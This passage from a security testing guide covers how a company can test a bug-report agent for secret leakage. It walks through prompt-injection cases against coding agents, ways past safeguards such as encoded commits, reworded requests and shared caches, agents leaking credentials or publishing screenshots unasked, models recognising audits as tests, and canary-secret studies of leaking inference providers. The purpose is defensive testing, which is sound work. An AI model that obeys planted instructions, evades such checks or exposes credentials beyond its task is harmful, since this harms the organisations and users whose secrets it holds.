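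The bug-report company can run a fixed set of attacks after every change, to check whether something has become worse, and an adaptive round before the first release and after major changes. In the adaptive round, someone who did not build the defences reads each trace, decides why the attack failed, changes one thing and tries again. The team sets the number of tries beforehand and records it with the result, because finding no leak after 300 tries is much stronger evidence than finding none after three. The team then adds any successful attack to the fixed set. The engineers who write the defences should not see the whole set, or they may block those particular texts and little else.

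### What suppliers report for their models

Model suppliers also run injection tests and publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the card's main figures, and Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives a coding figure from an earlier card. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports a result that OpenAI published on 7 October.

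| Model | Test | Tries allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 2.0% of attacks succeeded |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | 15 | 2.6% succeeded |
| Claude Fable 5 | Same | 15 | 2.8% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | 15 | 5.5% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Not given | None succeeded |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% succeeded |
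| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | Not given | Score of 97.13% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic has since released a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's score of 97.13% would leave a failure rate of about 3%, which is numerically close to the Anthropic results, but the tests differ. If the 3% was measured on single tries, it would be worse than a 2% failure rate after 15 tries. The same OpenAI model scored 99.99% against direct injection, where the hostile instruction arrives in the user's own message. The 97.13% score is the relevant one for an agent that reads strangers' bug reports.

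Google's resistance to prompt injection is harder to judge. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that Google reported only relative improvements. Anthropic published attack success rates for between 1 and 200 attempts, with and without its extra safeguards, while neither Google nor OpenAI published rates for repeated attempts. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a set of tests based on office work, is the only known one in which attacks succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model resists injection very well, but PromptArmor is using this claim to promote its own product.

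An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, gives results from an external test with 19 scenarios. Attacks on Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time with one try and 4.8% with 100. The notes also give 0.1% for one try, without explaining the difference. For the weakest of the 14 models, one of Google's earlier Gemini models, the rate with 100 tries was 75.6%. Anyone can send the bug-report agent a hundred reports, so the company should look at the rates for many tries.

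### Why a supplier's figure does not carry over

If the bug-report company's agent runs on a model with a 2% success rate for attackers, attacks on the agent could still succeed much more or less often, because the rate also depends on the agent's software and job. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's development kit and 35.6% in OpenClaw, a popular agent program. Part of that gap may come from the stand-in agent, which also used OpenAI's kit. The differences between jobs are larger. With OpenAI's kit, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 79.3% of coding tasks and 7.0% of research tasks, so the overall figure of 46.7% would be a poor estimate for either kind of agent.

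Suppliers also simplify the attack so that they can repeat it thousands of times. For the Beam report, Gray Swan recorded 85 real sessions of coding and personal agents. It replayed each session on the new model from the point where the hostile text came in, and chose goals that the model could achieve in one turn. But to leak its settings file, the bug-report agent might have to search the repository, open the file and then write the comment. What the agent does at each step could make the leak more or less likely, and a single-turn test doesn't measure that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns against comparing models on these results, because replaying a session on a different model can produce odd behaviour and Gray Swan trained its attacking software against Claude models.

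Safeguards outside the model are another difference. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections it uses in production. A supplier's own product may therefore be safer than its model was in testing, while a company that builds its own agent may get only some of those protections. The supplier also can't test workflow files it hasn't seen. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers, deployers and toolmakers share responsibility for agent security and that agents with different designs need different controls.

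A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice, up from 32% for Opus 5. These were general audits of behaviour, so the share in injection tests could be quite different. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, so readers can't correct for it.

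Supplier figures are still useful for shortlisting models, and a sharp rise from one version to the next is a reason to delay an upgrade. To find out how much its own set-up changes the result, the bug-report company can run the same fixed set twice with the same model, once in a bare harness with a single tool for posting comments and once in the full copy of its pipeline. If the key leaks more often in the full copy, something the company added is the cause, such as a tool, a permission or a line in the prompt. Its engineers can then remove the additions one at a time until the rate falls.

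## Leakage paths found in software build pipelines

Testers can start with the leakage paths that security researchers have already traced in real build pipelines. Most begin with text that a stranger posts on GitHub, in an issue or a pull request (a proposed code change). When an outsider sends a pull request from a personal copy of the repository, GitHub by default withholds the repository's secrets from the workflows it triggers. But a workflow triggered by a new issue runs in the main repository, with whatever secrets the workflow's author gave it. The bug-report agent is triggered this way, so any stranger can start it in an environment that holds the cloud key.

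### From a public issue to a public comment

*PromptPwnd* (Daelman, December 2025) describes an attack on Google's public repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent. A workflow put the title and body of each new issue into the agent's prompt. The job held a key for the Gemini model, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could edit issues. The agent could run only four commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. These were enough to leak a key, because the agent could edit a public issue to include it.

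Google's developers passed the issue text through environment variables. This prevents an older attack in which part of an issue title runs as a shell command, but the text still reaches the model, which may follow instructions in it.

Daelman's employer, Aikido Security, rehearsed the attack in a private copy of the repository with test credentials. The agent wrote the credentials into the issue body, where a tester who searched only the comments would have missed them. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

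Aikido also says the flaw affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, which it doesn't name. It had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows it found, and in some cases the attacker would need a collaborator's permissions. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws, so the count also serves as marketing.

The most important setting was the one that controls who can start the agent. By default, Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents for GitHub run only for users with write access to the repository, but a maintainer can turn that check off. Aikido found that with the check off, it could almost always get a privileged token out of a workflow that used Anthropic's agent. OpenAI's agent became vulnerable only if the maintainer also weakened a second setting.

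Security researcher Aonan Guan published a broader demonstration in April 2026, having worked on part of it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan called the method "Comment and Control", a play on the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct malicious software. GitHub carries both the hostile instruction and the stolen key, so the attacker needs no such server. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

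The method worked on agents from three vendors. Google's agent read an issue and its comments, then posted its own Gemini key as a public comment. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws, followed instructions in a malicious pull request title and reported the job's keys as one of its findings. That agent had inherited all of the job's environment variables and had unrestricted tools. Strangers could exploit it only in repositories that give secrets to workflows started by outsiders' pull requests, which GitHub does not do by default.

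Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It replied that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" and blocked the one command Guan had used to find the keys. Google paid $1,337 and added protective wording to its agent's system prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan objects that both agents kept the tools that made the leak possible, but did not try to fully bypass Anthropic's fix.

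The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the vendors published an advisory. A company running an older version may therefore never learn that it is exposed, which is a good reason for the bug-report company to run these tests itself. In August 2026, researchers from the security company Novee presented further critical flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that they found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories with default settings.

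A public comment can also expose secrets that are not credentials. In *GitLost*, Levi tested GitHub's own workflow agents, which GitHub had designed to work without access to credentials. The agent could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. A stranger's issue, written as a routine request from a sales manager, led it to copy a file from a private repository into a public comment. GitHub's safeguards had blocked earlier versions of the request, but a small change in the wording got past them. The leak depended on read access across the whole organisation, which an agent that only answers issues in one repository rarely needs.

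### Instruction files in a pull request

Many recent models ignore hostile instructions in a pull request's description, but an outsider can also put them in the repository file where coding agents look for standing instructions. The harness presents that file's contents to the model as guidance from the project's owner. If the workflow downloads the proposed version of the code before it starts the agent, an outsider can supply that guidance without anyone accepting the change.

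Isbarov and colleagues compared the two entry points in temporary repositories that ran real GitHub workflows. They asked Google's agent for its model key, using the same wording in a pull request's description and in an instruction file. With each of three Gemini models, the request failed in all five runs when it was in the description and succeeded in all five when it was in the file. The harness had given the file more authority, so a test that covered only descriptions would have made the agent look safe.

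To make the model key accessible, the researchers had to change the event that starts Google's workflow to one that gives secrets to outsiders' pull requests, so that result applies only to repositories that use such an event. The job's GitHub token, which the download step saves to disk, was accessible without this change. A maintainer can add one line to the workflow file to stop the step from saving the token.

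Of the nine models Isbarov and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks. However, five runs without a leak are still compatible with an attack success rate of up to 43%.

Besides GitHub, Isbarov and colleagues ran the token theft against a Claude-based agent on two other code-hosting sites, GitLab and Hugging Face. The attack worked in all five runs on every site when the request was in the instruction file. When the same request was in a pull request's description, it failed on GitHub and GitLab but worked every time on Hugging Face, possibly because the agent there gives descriptions and instruction files equal authority. A company that moves its agent to another site should rerun its tests, even if the model and prompt stay the same.

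### From an issue or pull request to a job log

In Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review, the keys also appeared in the job log, which records what the job's programs print. Guan considers the log the stealthier way to extract keys, because maintainers seldom read it and an attacker can collect the keys there without leaving a trace in the pull request's discussion.

Staff who delete a comment containing a leaked secret may leave a second copy of the secret in public view. Detailed logging helps testers see what the agent did, but it can put a planted key in a log that would not contain it in production, so testers should use production's logging settings for at least some runs.

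### From an issue to a commit

When a maintainer assigns an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, the agent writes code for it and opens a pull request. Guan put hostile instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub's website doesn't display. The maintainer saw a harmless request and assigned the issue to the agent, which committed a file containing four credentials.

GitHub had given this agent three safeguards. The first removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell, but other programs on the same machine still held them, and the shell could inspect those programs. The second scanned each commit for text that looked like a token, but it missed these credentials because the agent had encoded the file. The third was a firewall that allowed connections only to approved sites. GitHub had to be one of those sites because the agent sends commits there, and the credentials left in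 one of those commits.

GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue it could not reproduce. After Guan sent more evidence from the agent's code, GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the exposure an architectural limitation it was exploring ways to reduce.

The commit was public as soon as the agent pushed it, so rejecting the pull request would not have prevented the leak. The tester has to search every branch the agent writes to, decoding files that look like meaningless data before searching them. A clean result from GitHub's own scanner proves little, because the scanner passed this file.

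### From an issue to a changed workflow

An agent can also give an attacker access to a secret that the agent never reads. *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes a case that Adnan Khan found in the same Copilot agent in May 2025, two days after GitHub released a preview. An outsider opened an ordinary feature request and waited for a maintainer to assign it to the agent. In the seconds before the agent read the request, the outsider edited it to ask for a new workflow as well. The agent committed the workflow to a branch of the main repository, where workflows can use the repository's secrets. The outsider then started the workflow by sending a pull request to that branch.

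GitHub had foreseen part of the danger and required a developer to approve any workflow run that the agent triggered, but the rule didn't cover runs that other people triggered. GitHub had been stricter with Dependabot, an older tool that proposes updates to the outside software a project uses. Workflows that Dependabot starts get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets.

GitHub blocked the outsider's trigger within two days of the report and closed the editing gap in July 2025. In December, Khan confirmed that another flaw, reported the day after the first, was still present. Khan also expects some developers to tire of approving the agent's runs and automate the approval, which would undo the remaining protection.

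An agent can leak a secret through a job that it writes but does not run. The leak happens later, when the job runs, so searching the agent's transcript and outputs does not find the secret. To test for this, testers can plant a key in the repository's secrets store under a name that no existing workflow uses. After the agent finishes, they check whether it added or changed a workflow file, and whether a test account without write access can start that workflow. If the account can start it, the planted key is exposed.

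### From an issue, through a shared cache, to a release credential

An attacker apparently used the longest of these chains in an actual attack. On 21 December 2025, the company behind Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow to its public repository that used Claude to sort new issues. The settings let Claude run shell commands and let anyone with a GitHub account trigger the workflow. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) described this as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

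The issue-sorting job had few valuable secrets. Its GitHub token could read the code and write to issues but could not change the code, and its only other secret was a key for Anthropic's model. But GitHub lets workflows on a repository's main branch share a cache of downloaded files to speed up later builds. Code running in the issue-sorting job could leave altered files in that cache, and the nightly release job, which held the tokens for publishing Cline's software, would later load them.

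The nightly job used its tokens to publish only test versions, but a thief could use them to publish the real extension to millions of developers. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the stores for editor extensions tie a token to the publisher rather than to one product.

Khan confirmed that the first step worked, using a copy of the repository and a personal Anthropic key. The agent obeyed the hostile title in every attempt. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and sent several reminders, then published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials.

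Cline replaced the tokens for the extension stores, but someone deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, and the exposed one stayed active. Cline checked its work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list this one. On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they had valid Cline credentials. Khan passed the warning on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

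On 17 February someone used the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. The package stayed up for about eight hours, from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, according to The Hacker News (2026). It also installed OpenClaw, an agent program that is not malicious, but an attacker could have used the same method to run any code on users' machines. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites a count of roughly 4,000 downloads from the security company StepSecurity.

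The evidence that the thief came in through the agent is strong but circumstantial. Cline's explanation follows the chain of attack Khan described, and Khan found odd failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that matched the traces of a known cache-attack tool. Neither account identifies the hostile issue, and Khan says only that the agent was the most obvious way in. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent.

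A rehearsal of only the issue-sorting job would have missed the danger, because the valuable token was in another job. The bug-report company should therefore copy every job that shares a cache with the agent's job and plant a publishing token in the release job. To test the link between these jobs without hostile text, it can have the agent's job save a harmless marked file in the cache and then look for that file in the release job. Cline's mistake with npm is also easy to rehearse. An engineer should revoke a test credential and then try to use it, as Cline now requires for real credentials.

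### A customer's note in a failed test

All of these paths start with text that somebody posts on a code-hosting site. Mikhalev (2026), in *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, studied an entry point that most teams would consider internal. Cypress automatically operates a website and checks what appears on the page. When a check fails, the error message quotes the text that Cypress found, and some of that text may come from customers.

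Mikhalev built a small orders page and gave one order a long delivery note that ended with instructions to an AI assistant. The page was supposed to shorten such notes but didn't, so the test failed and the error message quoted the whole note. An agent then read the failed run and wrote a summary for the team. The note's instructions were to leave the failure out of the summary, send the details to an outside address, use a shell and a screenshot tool, and post a link containing data from the run.

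Over 55 runs in November 2026, one of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 summaries (about 95%). The other two did so in 12 and 9. Mikhalev used one note and one small test system, so the rates are weak evidence about other models, but the range shows how much a routine change of model could matter.

The limits around the agent stopped every attempt. The agent held no credentials for the test service, the chat system or the servers. It could read the run only through one service and post only once, through another. A company that recorded successful attacks but not the attempt rate would therefore have rated all three models equally.

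The two more cautious models still copied the hostile note into nearly every summary they wrote. A person would probably ignore it, but another agent that reads the team's chat might not. Mikhalev rejects filtering as a solution because a strict filter would remove the details the agent needs to explain the failure.

The bug-report company already counts crash logs as an entry point. If it later gives an agent the results of its own tests, it should also put hostile text in the test data.

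### Leaks that resistance to injection cannot stop

An agent's harness can leak a secret by running a command before the model has a chance to refuse it. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes Clawsights, a malicious skill that Datadog Security Labs found posing as a leaderboard for Claude Code users. Claude Code skills can contain commands that the harness runs while preparing the text for the model, so that it can insert their output. In a controlled reproduction, one of these commands fetched the developer's GitHub token and sent it to an outside address before the model read the finished text and refused to run the skill.

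The agent never tried to send anything, so the attempt rate in such a test would be zero even if the token leaked every time. A log of the model's inputs and outputs would show only a correct refusal. The evidence is in the harness's record of the commands it ran and in the traffic that reaches the collector, and recording of both must start before the harness loads anything. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes how code from a repository can run even earlier, after a developer marks the project as trusted but before they type anything.

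An agent may also give away a secret that nobody asked for. In a test at the identity company Okta, Kirk and Daly (*Phishing the agent*, 2026) told an OpenClaw agent to fill in an enquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. The form asked for an email address and other routine details. The agent put its entire credential store in the email field, including a password, an API key (which gives a program access to an online service) and a GitHub token. Neither the page nor the user had asked for credentials, and the system prompt had merely told the agent that it could use a credential management tool.

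Kirk and Daly describe a single case, and the agent ran on a small model whose makers had removed the usual safeguards, so a leading model may never do this. The case is still a reason to run some tests without hostile text. Okta saw a separate, milder case in which an agent was asked for a token that gave access to a test email account. The agent posted the token in a chat and immediately warned that it was now unsafe and needed replacing.

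The same kind of accident has happened outside the laboratory. Coding agents published more than 13,000 internal screenshots from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories, according to *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026). Some of the screenshots showed customers' billing records. Developers had asked for before-and-after pictures of their changes, but GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to pull requests, so the agents created public repositories to hold them.

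*Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) explains why companies missed the published screenshots. In 93% of cases the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, which the company's checks did not cover, and most scanners for leaked secrets read text, not images. The leak depended on the agent's permission to create a public repository. A test for this path needs an invented customer name on the screen that the agent captures, and someone has to check the screenshots by eye or with text-recognition software.

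Repetition can make an accidental leak worse. The coding assistant that Udinmwen describes repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. To catch this, testers should give the agent the same ordinary task several times, including after someone has corrected it, and search each session separately for secrets.

### Where to plant a secret and where to look

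The bug-report company can start with the first, third and sixth rows of this table, because its agent reads public issues and shares a pipeline with a release job.

| Path | Permission that matters | Where to plant the secret | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public issue to comment or edited issue | Strangers can start the agent, which can write to issues | The job's environment variable | Comments, issue titles and bodies, old versions, notification emails |
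| Instruction file in a pull request to review comment | The job loads files from a change nobody has accepted | The settings file where the download step saves its token | Review comments and the job log |
| Issue or pull request to job log | Outsiders can read the log | The job's environment variable | The log, opened from an outside account |
| Issue to commit | The agent can push to a public branch | The environment of the program that runs the agent | Every branch, after decoding the files |
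| Issue to changed workflow | The agent can write workflow files that outsiders can start | The secrets store, under an unused name | New workflow files, and the logs and traffic of the jobs they start |
| Issue to shared cache to release job | Both jobs use the same cache | The release job's publishing token | The release job's log and traffic |
| Public issue to private code to comment | The agent can read other repositories | A unique phrase in a private test repository | Comments in the public repository |
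| Failed test to team summary | The agent can post links or contact outside addresses | The data from the test run | Summaries, links, tool calls and the collector |
| Skill or project file to web request | The harness runs commands before the model reads the text | The developer's stored GitHub login | The collector and the harness's command record, from start-up |
| Ordinary web form to its owner | The agent can read a whole credential store | One entry in that store | Every field that the imitation website receives |
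| Screenshot to new public repository | The agent can create public repositories | An invented name on the screen | Images in every account the agent can use |

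## Leakage through model providers and intermediaries

Unless the company runs the model itself, everything that enters the agent's context goes to another company's servers, including any secret a tool returns. Testers can search comments, commits and job logs for a planted key, but they cannot search the model provider's servers. A test confined to the company's own pipeline can show that a key was sent in a model call, but not who read it afterwards.

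### Who can read a model call

The harness resends the whole session with every model call, according to Together AI's *Making open models work for long-horizon agentic workloads*. If the bug-report agent opens a settings file in its third step and finishes in its twentieth, the key in that file goes out in 17 requests, and a thief who obtains any one of them has the key.

Security Arsenal, a security vendor, describes a decoy server that ended up in directories of free model services and received a real coding agent's session. The request contained the conversation history, file listings, directory paths and a list of the tools the agent could run on the developer's machine. Whoever runs such a server also writes the replies and could include a command for the harness to run.

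Several companies may handle one request. An inference provider runs the model on its own machines, and often did not develop it. A router, such as OpenRouter, gives customers a single account and passes each request to one of many providers. A reseller sells access to models that somebody else runs. Some companies also put their own gateway in front of these services. The gateway may hold the company's keys for its model providers, and Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on one built with LiteLLM. Encryption protects a request between machines, but each intermediary can normally read the whole prompt and reply.

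### The Dragos study

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on what happens to this text. From July to November 2026, a team led by HD Moore, creator of the penetration-testing tool Metasploit and chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, sent about two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services. The secrets were AWS keys for empty accounts, SSH passwords, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). Each secret went into one prompt to one provider, so the team could trace any use of it to that prompt.

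The secrets exposed break-ins at three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest, a thief got a couple of hundred AWS keys by taking every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. The thief tried some of them within hours, listing storage folders, searching for more credentials and attempting to create new users. The keys appeared in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. In the other two break-ins, the stolen requests included some that Dragos had marked for zero data retention (ZDR), a setting under which a provider is not supposed to store the prompt.

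Others read prompts without breaking in. One marketplace sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and some resellers had turned on logging and read the requests. One of them, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in to Dragos's servers. The same machine then tested several planted AWS keys. One of those keys had gone through a different router, whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

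Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes through these services and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Hidden tokens are a problem for an agent even if nobody steals anything, because they could change how it responds to a prompt injection.

One Chinese AI laboratory's systems fetched the secret web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". They also fetched addresses from prompts sent to an American company that resold the laboratory's models. Moore's write-up did not name the laboratory. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos identified MiniMax as the company whose systems exposed data that users had asked it not to keep.

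anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises an explanation that MiniMax published on 24 November. A security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, logged them and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the addresses. It says it found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or replies had otherwise reached outsiders.

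### Observations and inferences

Dragos could see a secret being used, along with the time and the network address. It had to infer how the secret got there, and some of its inferences are firmer than others.

| Observation | Dragos's inference | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Some stolen keys came from requests that the provider rejected before any model ran | The thief copied requests where they first arrived | The thief read a log that included rejected requests |
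| One rented server used secrets from two providers | One attacker had broken into both | Two thieves shared or sold what they took |
| The thief took every planted request in certain windows | The thief copied real customers' requests too | The thief picked out Dragos's account, which seems unlikely |
| Slow login attempts came from home connections | Individual sellers were reading their logs | Someone else was using those home computers |
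| A secret link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after the request, though Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters | Whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt | They had a stored list of links, like the one MiniMax describes |

The alternatives in the last column matter less to a customer than to someone who wants to blame a particular company, because in every row somebody outside the expected route, or somebody who should not have kept the text, had the secret. The count of three breached providers is a minimum, because this kind of study cannot detect a thief who copies a prompt but never tries the fake key.

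### What OpenRouter and the providers disclosed

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all potentially affected customers. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is a provider's connection for a particular model), some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter says the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers. It had not named the three providers by 1 December. KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026), a German account, notes that neither company has said whether they are the three that Dragos found breached.

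Together AI's *Security event* (2026) discloses the exposure of customer prompts dating from June and July. The company had stored samples of customers' requests in a private Hugging Face repository for software testing. While working on a public GitHub repository, one of its coding agents committed a credential that gave access to the private one. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five of the researchers' planted credentials. The outsider then tried to use secrets found in the samples, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

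So a leak through a commit, of the kind Guan demonstrated on GitHub's Copilot agent, led to a second leak at companies unconnected to the first agent. Judging by Together's account, no attacker had to mislead the coding agent. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

Phala reported that an attacker took over one of its servers, which was handling customers' requests without Phala's full security measures. The attacker could read requests to one DeepSeek model that arrived through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November. These dates overlap with the late-October thefts, but Dragos has not said that Phala was the provider involved. At Novita, a routing fault sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service. Novita says third parties may have read or stored the contents, but does not say when this happened.

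A customer may not know that it depends on such a provider. People using the office application Notion had probably never heard of Fireworks AI, another inference company, when a breach there exposed some conversations with Notion's assistant (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*).

### What zero data retention covers

Definitions of zero data retention (ZDR) vary. OpenRouter's earlier page, *Zero Data Retention*, defines it as storing nothing for any period. OpenRouter now defines it as no routine storage after processing, with an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* contains a similar exception for images. Some OpenAI features may also store data to keep an application running even when ZDR is on, so a team has to check each feature its agent uses.

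Even a direct contract may not include ZDR for the model a company wants. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days if they used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic later announced a softer rule.

A provider can keep its promise not to retain prompts and still leak one, because an intruder on its server can copy the text while the provider processes it. As Moore put it, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." A zero-retention setting also binds only the company that receives the request, and that company may pass the text to others. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* explains that the company, which runs a router, excludes its independent operators from ZDR requests because it cannot verify which provider they actually use.

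Customers can also choose the wrong setting. On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that only store them. To exclude those as well, a customer has to separately restrict requests to zero data retention (ZDR) endpoints.

### Testing each model route before rollout

The company should start with the test from its tabletop list, recording every model call in the non-production pipeline and searching the text for planted keys, because a provider can't leak a key it never receives. If planted keys appear in the calls, or if the agent has to send private data to do its work, a small version of Moore's method can show whether anyone outside the company is using what the agent sends.

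Suppose the bug-report agent uses two routes. It reaches its main model directly through the model's developer, and it uses a router to reach a cheaper open model that summarises long crash logs. Engineers list both routes and any backup provider the router may choose when the first is busy. They then write a script that sends realistic requests over each route, using the agent's own account, model names and privacy settings. Every request contains a bug report, some code and a settings file with a new AWS key and a new web address. The key and the address are both useful because the thieves in Moore's study tried keys, while the laboratory's system opened links.

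The planted key has to work, because the engineers cannot search the provider's disks for an inert string. It also has to be permanent, because the alarm must keep working after the test ends. The script runs on a separate machine with internet access and nothing real on it, because the closed test network would block the connections the engineers want to see.

A script is better than the agent for this job. An agent with a browser might open the link or put the key in a comment. The script asks for a one-word label and stores the reply privately. Engineers should also turn off any web search the provider offers, because a legitimate search could open the link and look like a leak.

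The register records the time, route, model and settings of each request, along with the provider that handled it if the reply includes that information. The team also keeps a few secrets in the register that it never sends. If somebody uses one of those, the leak came from the register or the company's own machines. The engineers use one spare key and open one spare link to check that both alarms work.

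If somebody reads and uses a random share q of the requests on a route, the chance of at least one alarm from n requests is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 1%, 100 requests give a 63% chance and 300 give about 95%. But theft may not be random. The late-October thief took everything in a few short windows, so 300 requests sent on one afternoon could all miss. Sending one an hour for about two weeks uses about as many requests and is more likely to overlap with a window.

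The team then waits, and four weeks is a reasonable period before relying on the result, though the alarms can stay on after that. The planted keys in the largest breach drew attempts within hours, but links can take longer. According to 송's (2026) Korean account, *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, test links sent to MiniMax models were opened 40 to 130 hours later. The link in the workplace chat appeared after 24 days, and one large American provider was still visiting a link more than two months after a single request.

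### Tracing a hit, and reading silence

When someone uses a planted secret, engineers can tell which request contained it and what route that request took, but several companies may have handled the request. Engineers can narrow the search by sending requests to the same provider by two routes, or to the same model through two providers.

| Secrets that somebody used | Likely place of the leak |
|---|---|
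| Those sent through the router, whichever provider handled them | The router, or a company that only the router uses |
| Those sent to one provider, both directly and through the router | That provider, or a company behind it |
| Those sent to one model, whichever provider ran it | The model's developer |
| Some that the team never sent | The register, or the company's own machines |

One hit is rarely enough for this comparison, so the team may need to send a second batch through the suspect routes. An attempt to log in with the key is strong evidence of theft, but a visit to the link is weaker evidence because it may come from an automatic security check, as MiniMax says happened in its case. Such a visit shows that a program processed the text, but not that a person read it.

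Engineers can sometimes find hidden intermediaries. If a model accepts images by URL, they can give it the URL of an image on their own server and see which machine fetches it. A faulty request may also return an error message that includes another company's name. Neither method reveals an intermediary that forwards everything unchanged.

The absence of alarms is weak evidence that a provider keeps prompts safe, for more reasons than in a test of the company's own pipeline. A provider may break its promise and store every prompt for a month without setting off an alarm, because a planted secret raises one only when someone uses it. A thief may have too many stolen prompts to try every key in them. The provider may also be broken into for the first time a week after the test. The company can report that 300 planted secrets raised no alarm in four weeks, but it cannot conclude that the provider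 deletes the company's prompts.

### Permission from suppliers

Sending a few fake secrets through the company's own account looks much like its ordinary use of the service. Suppliers' terms may still restrict security testing or automated probing, so the lawyer should read them first, including the router's and the cloud company's rules on planted keys. Deliberately faulty requests are more likely to need permission than ordinary ones. If the team asks for permission, it should describe the method but not the account or dates, because a supplier that could identify the test requests could handle them more carefully than others.

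Nobody should scan or log in to a machine that used a planted key, because it may belong to another victim. The team should save the records, tell the supplier privately and replace any real credentials sent over the same route. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, similarly asks customers who used three of those models on its platform to treat every secret they sent as exposed, check prompts and replies for keys, and revoke any they find.

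### Shorter routes and cleaner prompts

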